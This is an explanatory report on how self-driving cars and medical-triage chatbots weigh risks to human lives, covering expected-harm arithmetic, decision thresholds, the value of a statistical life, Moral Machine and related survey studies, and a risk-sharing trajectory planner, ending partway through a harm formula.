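# Do AI systems weigh human lives as people do? Evidence from self-driving cars and medical triage

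## What does it mean for a machine to weigh a life?

Computer systems increasingly make decisions in which one person's safety competes with another's, or with time and money. Self-driving cars choose speeds and distances on streets full of people. Transplant services rank patients with formulas. Chatbots built on language models, which are AI systems that learn from text, advise people on whether their symptoms require hospital care. Engineers, doctors, economists and philosophers study how these systems trade one harm against another, and how closely those trade-offs match the ones people would make.

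Much of the public debate uses the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, objected that the people on the tracks face certain death, while road safety deals almost entirely with probabilities. The weighing that machines do every day is also mostly probabilistic.

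A self-driving car may come up behind a slow cyclist on a two-lane road while a vehicle approaches in the other lane. The car can wait, pass close to the cyclist and stay clear of the oncoming vehicle, or give the cyclist plenty of room and use more of the other lane. Waiting delays the passenger, a close pass endangers the cyclist, and a wide pass moves some of the danger to the passenger and anyone in the oncoming vehicle. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, the researcher Iyad Rahwan defends the trolley problem as an abstraction of these trade-offs in lane position and overtaking.

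A man might tell a chatbot that his chest has felt tight for an hour. He may have pulled a muscle, or he may have an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Chest pain brings more than seven million visits a year to American emergency departments, and as few as 10% of those patients have the syndrome, according to *Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019). A chatbot that sent everyone with chest pain to the emergency department would send most of them unnecessarily, while one that sent no one would leave some at home with a heart attack.

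The car's software and the chatbot can both weigh lives without any code that explicitly sets the value of a life. A car that squeezes past a cyclist when it could have waited saves a few seconds by putting the cyclist in some danger, so it trades risk against time at some rate. The chatbot's advice also makes a trade-off at some rate.

### Risk and objectives

In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean a danger, its cause or its likelihood. In risk analysis, it means expected harm, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. In Goodall's example, a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has a risk of one expected death.

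A Google patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), applies the same multiplication to driving. It describes a car stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would improve the car's view but add some danger. In the table Goodall reproduces, hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. Losing useful camera information has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives a penalty of 1. On these figures, a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing useful camera information. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and may not match anything in a real car.

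Engineers can, in principle, check probabilities against what happens on the road, but severities require judgement. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimate it from the masses, speeds and angle of a collision. They also make ethical decisions by deliberately leaving out age and sex and by declining to rule on whether death is worse than a lifelong injury.

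A severity has no effect until it is included in an objective, the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. Objectives are expressed as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, and as costs in motion planning, which are rewards with the sign reversed (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*). A driving objective has to combine many things, including progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel and the passenger's comfort. The weight on a person's safety is the size of the harm term relative to the others.

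Engineers can set that weight by hand, as in the patent. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) show that the choice of weights can change which manoeuvre scores best. They simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where the law forbids overtaking, and scored four manoeuvres from the standpoint of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored best and staying behind scored worst, but other weights put other manoeuvres first. The simulated road had no oncoming traffic. The ranking also depends partly on the scoring method, because the cyclist's score falls the longer a car follows, so waiting lowers both the driver's score and the cyclist's.

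Engineers can also fit the objective to data. They record how people drive, or which of two outcomes people choose, and search for the function that best explains the record. Nobody has to write down the weights of the resulting learned objective. Company practice can be harder to classify. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes training its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties for the model's actions, while a second model, the Critic, flags poor driving. The Critic covers safety, traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Training on all of these requires some tradeoff between comfort and danger, but Waymo gives no figures. A separate layer of software checks each planned path against physical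 limits and traffic law, and can block a path no matter how well it scores on comfort.

Both kinds of objective can go wrong when they rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. Knox and colleagues found driving research that rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane. That usually goes with good driving, but it is a poor thing to reward when the car should move over for a cyclist.

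Finally, a weight may exist only in behaviour. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model asked to triage patients without stated priorities still makes an implicit trade-off between the two possible errors. This applies to consumer services such as ChatGPT Health as well as to models in a laboratory. Geisslinger and colleagues note that governments already weigh acceptable risk against traffic flow when they set urban speed limits, though no statute gives the ratio.

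### The threshold rule

For the man with chest pain, the arithmetic is short. The chatbot can miss an emergency, or it can send him to hospital for nothing. Let *k* be the cost ratio, the number of times worse the missed emergency is, and let *p* be the probability that he has an emergency. If a needless trip costs 1, a missed emergency costs *k*. Staying at home then has an expected cost of *p* × *k*, and going to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Going is the better choice when *pk* is larger than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to:

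*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

| Cost ratio *k* | What it means | Send to hospital above | Patient with a 10% chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A missed emergency is ten times as bad | about 9% | goes, narrowly |
| 1 | Both errors are equally bad | 50% | stays at home |
| 0.1 | A needless trip is ten times as bad | about 91% | stays at home |

The patient in the last column is the same man with the same symptoms, and every row agrees on how likely he is to be ill. Only the ratio differs. (The 10% comes from people who had already gone to an emergency department. Among people asking a chatbot at home the share could well be lower.)

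The rule is much older than chatbots. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one, so *B*/*H* takes the place of *k*. Clinicians follow a similar rule without doing the algebra. They may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy, an example from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

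The Dutch survey behind *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* gives a rough human figure for chest pain. Family doctors generally wanted at most 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals, and *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* gives the upper figure as 50 for each true case. If these numbers are taken as how many times worse a missed case is than an unnecessary referral, doctors would refer a patient once the chance of a true case reached about 2% to 4%. This estimate is loose because the doctors gave a limit for all their referrals together, while the threshold applies to the most doubtful patient they would still refer. Their real threshold would, if anything, be lower.

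Yamin and colleagues hold that no value of the cost ratio *k*, including 50, is correct everywhere, because a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent may reasonably want different ones. The rule also takes the probability *p* as given, so a sensible *k* does little good if *p* is wrong.

### The value of a statistical life

A cost ratio compares one error with another. Governments that build roads and regulate cars also have to compare deaths with money, and for this they use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation currently sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, updated March 2026).

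The term "value of a statistical life" misleads people, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) acknowledges. The figure puts a price on a reduction in risk. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their yearly chance of dying by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million, though nobody knows, before or after, whose life the money would save.

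The sum does not apply to a named person in mortal danger. It is based on the assumption that willingness to pay grows in proportion to the risk, so that someone who pays $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to remove a risk of five in 10,000. The department says that this stops being true once the payment becomes a large part of a person's income. By the same proportion, someone with an ordinary income would pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Goodall adds that nobody has the right to kill someone by paying that amount, and that people do not consult the figure when miners are trapped underground. He suggests that risk calculations for cars should raise the value of a life steeply as death becomes more likely.

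For the cyclist, though, the risks are small enough for the method to apply. Goodall quotes two official figures of the time, $9.4 million for a statistical life and $13.30 for an hour of one traveller's time. At those values, a 30-second wait behind a bicycle costs a lone passenger about 11 cents. Passing is worth it only if it adds less than about a one-in-85-million chance of a death, and counting injuries would lower that limit. This calculation only illustrates the method and doesn't describe any actual car.

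The department's policy is to apply one value to everyone, whatever their age or income, but agencies have departed from this approach. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that it later described as double-counting children's lives, and it returned to a single value in February 2026, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC Reverses Methodology to Measure Benefits of Safety Regulations* reports.

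### Stated and revealed preference

The department took its basic figure from wages. Employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, and in 2013 the department averaged the results of nine studies of this extra pay. It set aside others, including one with an estimate of about $36 million in 2012 dollars, which it judged implausibly high. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, meaning the value that people's choices imply. Stated preference is the value that people give when asked.

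People's real choices do not show a pure price for safety, because a worker may misjudge how dangerous a job is and a cyclist may buy a helmet partly for its looks. Surveys can describe the risk exactly, but the answers are hypothetical, and the sums people name have not consistently risen in proportion to the size of the risk.

Researchers can put the same two questions to a language model. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four model configurations a set of diagnosis problems, such as identifying heart disease from patient records. They asked for the probability of disease in one conversation and a decision in another, then computed the costs that best explained the decisions. (Under the simple threshold rule, a model that sends in every patient it rates above 20%, and no others, behaves as if *k* were 4.) They also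 asked the models what costs they applied. The stated costs matched between 24% and 60% of the actual decisions, depending on the model and the wording, while the costs inferred from the decisions matched between 61% and 82%. Some of this gap is expected because the researchers fitted the inferred costs to the decisions, and for one model, Llama, the gap almost vanished. Even so, a model's stated costs are weak evidence of how it weighs a missed disease when making decisions.

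### Three ways to harm someone

We can infer from a system's choice how much weight it gives a harm only if we know the probabilities it acted on, because the same harm can have different causes. A system that harms someone may have failed to perceive the person, perceived the person but mispredicted what would happen next, or got both right and given the harm too little weight.

An example from Goodall separates these faults. A car estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. It must decide whether to change lanes. Goodall assigns no magnitudes to the harms, but we can use the patent's: 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 10,000 for being hit by a vehicle in the next lane. For simplicity, we can assume that the car will hit the pedestrian if it stays in its lane and she runs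 out, and that changing lanes always causes a crash if the blind spot is occupied. Changing lanes then has an expected harm of 2% × 10,000, or 200.

| Fault | Pedestrian is there | She runs out | Magnitude | Expected harm of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 100,000 | 63,000 | changes lane |
| Perception | 0.1% | 70% | 100,000 | 70 | stays |
| Prediction | 90% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 90 | stays |
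| Weighting | 90% | 70% | 300 | 189 | stays |

In each of the last three cases, a witness would see the car hold its lane and strike a pedestrian, but the repair could be better sensors, a better model of how pedestrians move, or a different weight. The table shows that when perception and prediction are sound, the weight's magnitude must fall from 100,000 to about 300 before the car stays in its lane. A crash in a case this clear therefore suggests a sensing or prediction fault more than a low weight on hitting pedestrians. The choice of weight makes the difference in close cases, such as how much room to leave a cyclist who will probably ride straight on.

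Yamin and colleagues make the same distinction for medical triage. A model may miss an emergency because it judges the patient's condition poorly, because it gives too little weight to a missed emergency relative to a false alarm, or both. A test that records only the model's default advice cannot separate these causes.

In a car, the separation depends on how engineers built the software. In a pure end-to-end system, one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, and Waymo warns that it is hard to understand how such a system reaches decisions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's own fleet also runs on a model trained end to end. But that model also produces explicit lists of objects and predictions of how other road users will move. An investigator with access to those outputs could check whether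 the car had registered a cyclist and where it expected her to go. It is harder to look up how much her safety counted against the passenger's thirty seconds, so the investigator would have to infer that from how the car behaves over many such passes.

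## What do people judge when lives must be traded, and do they want machines to judge the same way?

An investigator who worked out how much weight a car had given the cyclist would still need a standard to compare it with, and the obvious one is human judgement. The largest attempt to measure that judgement for cars is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

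### The Moral Machine

Each visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed and clicks on whichever of two outcomes they prefer. Everyone's fate in each outcome is certain. In one published example, staying on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving will kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

The site builds these scenes from twenty characters, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat, and puts one to five of them on each side. A session has thirteen scenes. One is entirely random, and the other twelve test six contrasts twice each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against large, and high social status against low. The site also randomizes which group dies if the car does nothing,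 whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Several attributes change at once, so it is hard to tell from a single answer why a visitor gave it. A visitor who saves a girl crossing on a green signal may care about her age, her sex or the signal. Awad and colleagues separated these influences with conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many attributes at random and averages over all but one. For each attribute, they took the probability that visitors spared the side that had it and subtracted the probability that they spared the other side. A result of 0 means that the attribute made no difference on average, and 1 means that visitors always spared the side that had it.

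*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. Visitors always spared exactly one side, so each effect can be converted into a rough share of choices. An effect of 0.49 for youth means that the younger group survived in about 74.5% of the choices ((1 + 0.49)/2).

| Preference | Effect | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
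| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| High over low social status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues also ranked single characters against an ordinary adult. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman. Near the bottom, a criminal ranked slightly below a dog and above a cat.

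These effects measure how much more often visitors saved one group than another, not how much they valued each life. An effect of 0.49 would appear if three-quarters of visitors always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, or if every visitor saved the young three times in four. In neither case could we work out how many old people a visitor would trade for one child. The sizes of the effects also depend on which scenes the site shows. In the main data, age scenes always set younger characters against older ones. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, including equally many scenes with similar groups on both sides would roughly halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and sex, but would not change the effect of number. Saving more lives would then have the largest effect by a wide margin.

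Countries also differed from the global averages. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine effects were. They found three clusters: Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (Latin America, France and some places under French influence). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and a stronger preference for women, than the others did.

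Some of these differences correlate with economic and social conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally. Differences between individuals mattered less. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious people all leaned in the same direction on every contrast.

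### When people may treat lives equally

The respondents chose to visit the site. About 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census figures on age, sex, income and education, and the strongest effects barely changed. Reweighting helps only if, for example, the older women who visited the site think like the older women who didn't.

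Bigman and Gray, two critics of the experiment, provide better evidence on this point in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations. When forced to choose, these people answered in a way that closely matched the Moral Machine's participants. Self-selection therefore cannot explain much of the result, at least in those two countries.

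Bigman and Gray objected to the forced choice itself. Someone who thinks a car should ignore sex has no way to say so when the only options are to kill the man or the woman. They imagined a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. So Bigman and Gray gave half of their sample a third option, to treat both groups equally.

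In their reply, printed alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues criticized the wording of the options. The first two said that the car would kill someone, while the third said only that it would treat lives equally. They argued that the third car could be described just as accurately as one that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already run a second survey, of 843 Americans, in which the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features.

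| Contrast | Forced to choose | Chose equal treatment, first wording | Chose equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Young or old | 96.1% save the young | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More or fewer lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Support for treating young and old equally fell by 16 points when the wording mentioned killing again, but a majority still wanted the car to ignore age.

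Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data that seemed to support their result. After a session, users could adjust nine sliders, one for each preference, with the middle of each slider standing for equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and lawful pedestrians stayed strong, but the preference for higher social status did not. Users who had favoured executives over homeless people in the scenes most often set the social status slider to equal. But each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves.

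Both sets of data support saving more lives under every method, but they give almost no support to a car that sorts people by sex, fitness or status. Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars, and 89.9% preferred the one that took account of numbers and inaction but not personal features. Age is the contested feature, because people's answers depend on how researchers ask. Law may also override opinion on age, since the German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by personal features in 2017.

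Paulo and colleagues point out that "equal treatment" could mean ignoring who people are or choosing at random. A car that tossed a coin between one person and five would kill the five half the time, and hardly anyone in these surveys wanted to save the smaller group. Some of the 17.9% who chose equality over numbers may not have pictured that outcome.

### How much rare cases can tell us

De Freitas and colleagues, like Goodall, object that drivers hardly ever face such a choice. Awad and colleagues answer that nobody can estimate how often it happens, because drivers who die in a crash cannot report a dilemma and those who survive may not have noticed one. They add that however rare these cases are, we need to agree beforehand how a car should handle them.

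This is a fair reason to write a rule, but a weaker reason to think that answers about certain death can set the weights for ordinary driving. Paulo and colleagues offer a different defence, which philosophers use for thought experiments in general. An answer to one strange scene may be worth little, but if many people answer two nearly identical scenes differently, the detail that changed matters to them. On this view, researchers can use the Moral Machine to identify what people care about, such as the number of lives saved, but not to determine how much weight an engineer should give it in a car's objective.

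### From certain death to risk

The site's scenarios specify with certainty who is ahead, such as a child, and that she will die if the car hits her. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) removed it in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, which reports two studies with 1,638 participants. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, participants chose whether the car should brake in its lane or swerve, and they knew the probabilities of the consequences in some versions but not in others. The researchers also asked how people judged the car after it had hurt somebody.

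Meder and colleagues found that people prefer a car to stay in its lane by default, which can conflict with minimising expected harm. If two collisions would be equally severe, a car that minimises expected harm should swerve as soon as swerving is even slightly less likely to hit someone. A person who prefers the default wants a stronger reason for the car to leave its lane. The default is also practical when nobody knows the probabilities, because expected harm can't then be calculated. In the Moral Machine, where outcomes were certain, the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine, at 0.06, so tests of that kind may understate how much people care about it.

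Krügel and Uhl studied decisions made before a crash is imminent. In their main example, as Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* recounts it, a self-driving car chooses its position in the lane, with a single cyclist on one side and a car carrying four people on the other. The total chance of a collision is lowest in the middle of the lane. Moving towards the cyclist makes the self-driving car less likely to hit the car carrying four people.

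Some invented numbers show why this is hard. They assume that a collision harms everyone in or on the vehicle that the car hits.

| Position | Cyclist collisions per million passes | Car collisions per million passes | All collisions | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Nearer the cyclist | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Moving closer to the cyclist causes more collisions but harms fewer people, and it doubles the danger to the cyclist. Counting severity can make the middle the better position again. If a collision hurts the cyclist five times as badly as it hurts each person in the other car, the total harm is 9 units in the middle and 12 nearer the cyclist. Each way of counting is defensible, but a car cannot follow all of them because they favor different positions.

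In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel and Uhl had people choose manoeuvres in interactive pictures of everyday traffic. These choices are closer to the decisions a car makes all day than anything in the Moral Machine. They differed significantly from what pure collision avoidance would produce, which suggests that programming a car only to avoid crashes would leave out part of what people want.

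### Four seconds at the wheel

These are all stated preferences, and people might act differently at the wheel. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in the driver's seat of a virtual-reality car travelling at 36 km/h. Fog hid the road ahead, so the driver had four seconds between seeing the figures in the two lanes and losing control of the car, 15 metres before impact. The researchers analysed data from 189 participants, whose average age was 24.

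Nearly all the drivers saved the larger group. When one adult stood in one lane and two in the other, 7 of the 189 drivers hit the two. With one against four, 12 hit the four. Drivers also spared children over adults and adults over the elderly. To check whether height explained the preference for children, the researchers added a kneeling adult as tall as the child, and drivers still preferred to spare the child.

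In a second scene, with one adult on the pavement and a group in the road, most drivers steered onto the pavement to save the group, although in the best-fitting model they did so consistently only once there were three people in the road. The researchers had expected drivers to protect the person on the pavement, who had not accepted the risks of the road.

In the last scene, the driver could save a group only by going over a cliff. About half of the participants consistently did so even for the smallest group, and the fitted point at which the sample as a whole switched to sacrificing themselves was between four and five people. These choices are hard to interpret. Participants who went over the cliff lost only an avatar, and Faulhaber and colleagues warn that some of the younger ones may have treated the experiment as a game. Some participants also said afterwards that the car was too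 slow to kill anyone, so those who drove straight on may have expected to save their own life and only injure the group.

Four seconds is also a generous amount of time to decide. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in one second, and a driver with only a second left may manage to brake or swerve. Paulo and colleagues describe human drivers' reactions in fatal accidents as mostly fast and emotional. Such a reaction depends on where the driver was looking and which way their hands moved, so it is hardly a judgement about whose life counts for more. Engineers decide how a car will behave long before any emergency and have time to debate it. If they copied what drivers do in the last second, they would build panicked reactions into the car. Drivers mostly weigh risks to others earlier, when they choose how fast to pass a school or how much room to leave a bicycle, and an experiment that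 fixes the car's speed at 36 km/h cannot capture that.

### The car for other people

The question raised by the virtual cliff is harder in a real car, where the passenger has a life to lose. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans on this question. In the first, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

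People answered differently when asked about buying a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with another person, in some versions a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a relative to minimise casualties. Participants still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale.

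In the fourth survey, people divided three sets of 100 points among several algorithms, one by how moral each algorithm was, one by how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and one by how likely they were to buy it. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for likelihood of buying.

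Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer on average if all cars minimised casualties, but each buyer has a reason to want an exception. Governments often solve such problems with mandates, such as school vaccination requirements, but respondents disliked that approach too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a rule requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that if self-driving cars are safer overall, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents.

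These are stated preferences from 2015, when almost nobody could buy or ride in such a car, and the researchers doubted that the gap would last. Someone who hails a robotaxi today chooses only whether to get in. The scenarios also made the passenger's death certain, and a person who refuses to die for ten strangers might readily accept the tiny extra risk of their car giving a cyclist more room. Still, the surveys show that a person can sincerely give different answers about the same car, depending on whether they are asked about traffic in general or about riding in the car themselves.

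### The same choice on another day

So far, different questions have produced different answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same question more than once. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared repeatedly. The researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82.

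In one of the harder pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week after the transplant. A had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work 40 hours a week. B had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Overall, 53% of answers favoured A and 47% favoured B.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose most often. Stability averaged 86.4% for this pair and at least 99% for three easy pairs, such as one in which the patient who would gain 20 years rather than 5 had also waited longer. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to the controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time, though this varied widely between individuals.

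A stability score of 86% reflects more noise than it may seem to, because random answers also score well above zero. Someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would appear about 59% stable, since one side usually comes up slightly more often than the other. A score of 86% is therefore roughly two-thirds of the way from coin-tossing to perfect consistency.

Careless clicking does not seem to be the main reason people answered the same question differently. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. Answers were less stable on pairs that people found difficult and took longer over. The statistical model that best described a person's choices also changed between sessions, so people may have weighed the features differently from one day to the next.

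A public average can still be useful when individuals' answers are unstable. If people waver in both directions, the changes largely cancel out in a big enough sample, which is one advantage of having 40 million decisions. Instability matters much more to anyone who wants to survey one person or a small panel of doctors once and build their values into a system. It is also concentrated in the contested cases, where a designer most needs guidance.

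### The repairman, the robot and the engineers

These findings don't show whether people want a machine to do what they would want a person to do. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested this in August 2025 by giving 1,002 American adults a version of the trolley problem. Four miners are trapped in a runaway train that will crash into a wall and kill them. Someone at the scene can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

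Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stands at the switch. In the second, an advanced repair robot does. The third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot, and participants again judge what the robot should do. In the fourth, the robot still works the switch, but participants judge what the engineers should program it to do. All participants judged whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it.

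| Whose decision people judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point difference in the last column is small enough to be chance. But participants were 13.4 points less likely to say that engineers should program the sacrifice than to say that a robot should make it when its origin wasn't mentioned. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.001).

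The evidence for a difference between the engineers and the repairman is weaker, because the 7.8-point gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). Chen and Xie describe the shift in judgement as marked, but nearly two-thirds of participants still wanted the engineers to program the robot to save the four.

Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the shift. One is that a repairman makes the decision once, while engineers set a rule for every future train. The other is that people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. A language model sorted participants' written explanations by theme, and the complaint that robots lack moral agency appeared in 12.4% of answers about the robot with known engineers and 7.6% of answers about the robot alone. Chen and Xie didn't tell participants whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained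 the robot on data. People might judge the two differently, which matters for self-driving cars because their makers now train much of their behaviour.

Earlier findings are mixed on whether people hold humans and machines to different standards. Chen and Xie cite thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues, in which people applied similar norms to humans and robots in trolley dilemmas but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. They also cite Kneer and Viehoff, who found that when a scarce resource had to be shared out, people more often wanted fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit if an AI system was deciding than if a human was. If that result holds up, an AI system that rations a treatment just as a hospital's doctors do could still disappoint the public.

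### Which human standard?

An engineer who wants a machine to weigh lives "as humans do" has to choose among several human standards. A car could do what people want a driver to do, what they want a car to do, or what they want its engineers to build. It could also follow what people approve of for traffic as a whole, or what they would accept as passengers. People usually want to save more lives if they can, so these standards mostly agree on that question. They differ on age, the passenger's own life, and how good a reason a car needs to leave its lane.

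People's inconsistency also limits how closely any machine can match them. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a contested kidney case 86% of the time. A system that had learned their preferences perfectly and always gave that answer would still disagree with them about one time in seven. If the system instead varied its answers as often as the person does, and independently, the two would agree only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Two of the person's own answers, if they also varied independently, would match equally often, so a test that requires more agreement than this requires the machine to match the person more often than the person's own answers match each other.

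Researchers already use the Moral Machine's averages to evaluate language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each model by how far its nine effects are from the human ones. The human effect for social status is 0.35, in favour of executives over homeless people. Other things being equal, a model that treated the two alike would score as further from human values than one that favoured the executive. Yet the most common slider setting among the site's users was to treat them equally.

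## How does a self-driving car divide risk among the people around it?

A car behind a cyclist has to choose a path even if people never agree on the standard it should meet. Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that estimates how much danger each possible path poses to each person nearby and compares how fairly the paths divide that danger. They described it in a 2022 preprint and a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and made the code public. Anyone can therefore use their formulas to work out which path the planner would choose.

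### Estimating the danger to each person

The planner generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and speed. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user nearby. It rules out the paths that are too dangerous, scores the rest with a formula and picks the one with the best score. The car follows that path for a moment, and then the planner starts again.

To estimate the collision probability used in each risk, the planner relies on a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The network gives each one a most likely route, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner then calculates how likely each road user is to be in the space the car will occupy at each moment.

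The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change each party's velocity. If road users A and B have masses *m* and speeds *v*, and collide at angle *α*, the change for A is:

Δ*v* = *m*<sub>B</sub>/(*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos *α*)

The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction makes the lighter party's velocity change more. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is moving at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 28 km/h, and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

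An S-shaped curve then converts this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

*H* = 1/(1 + e<sup>*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub></sup>)

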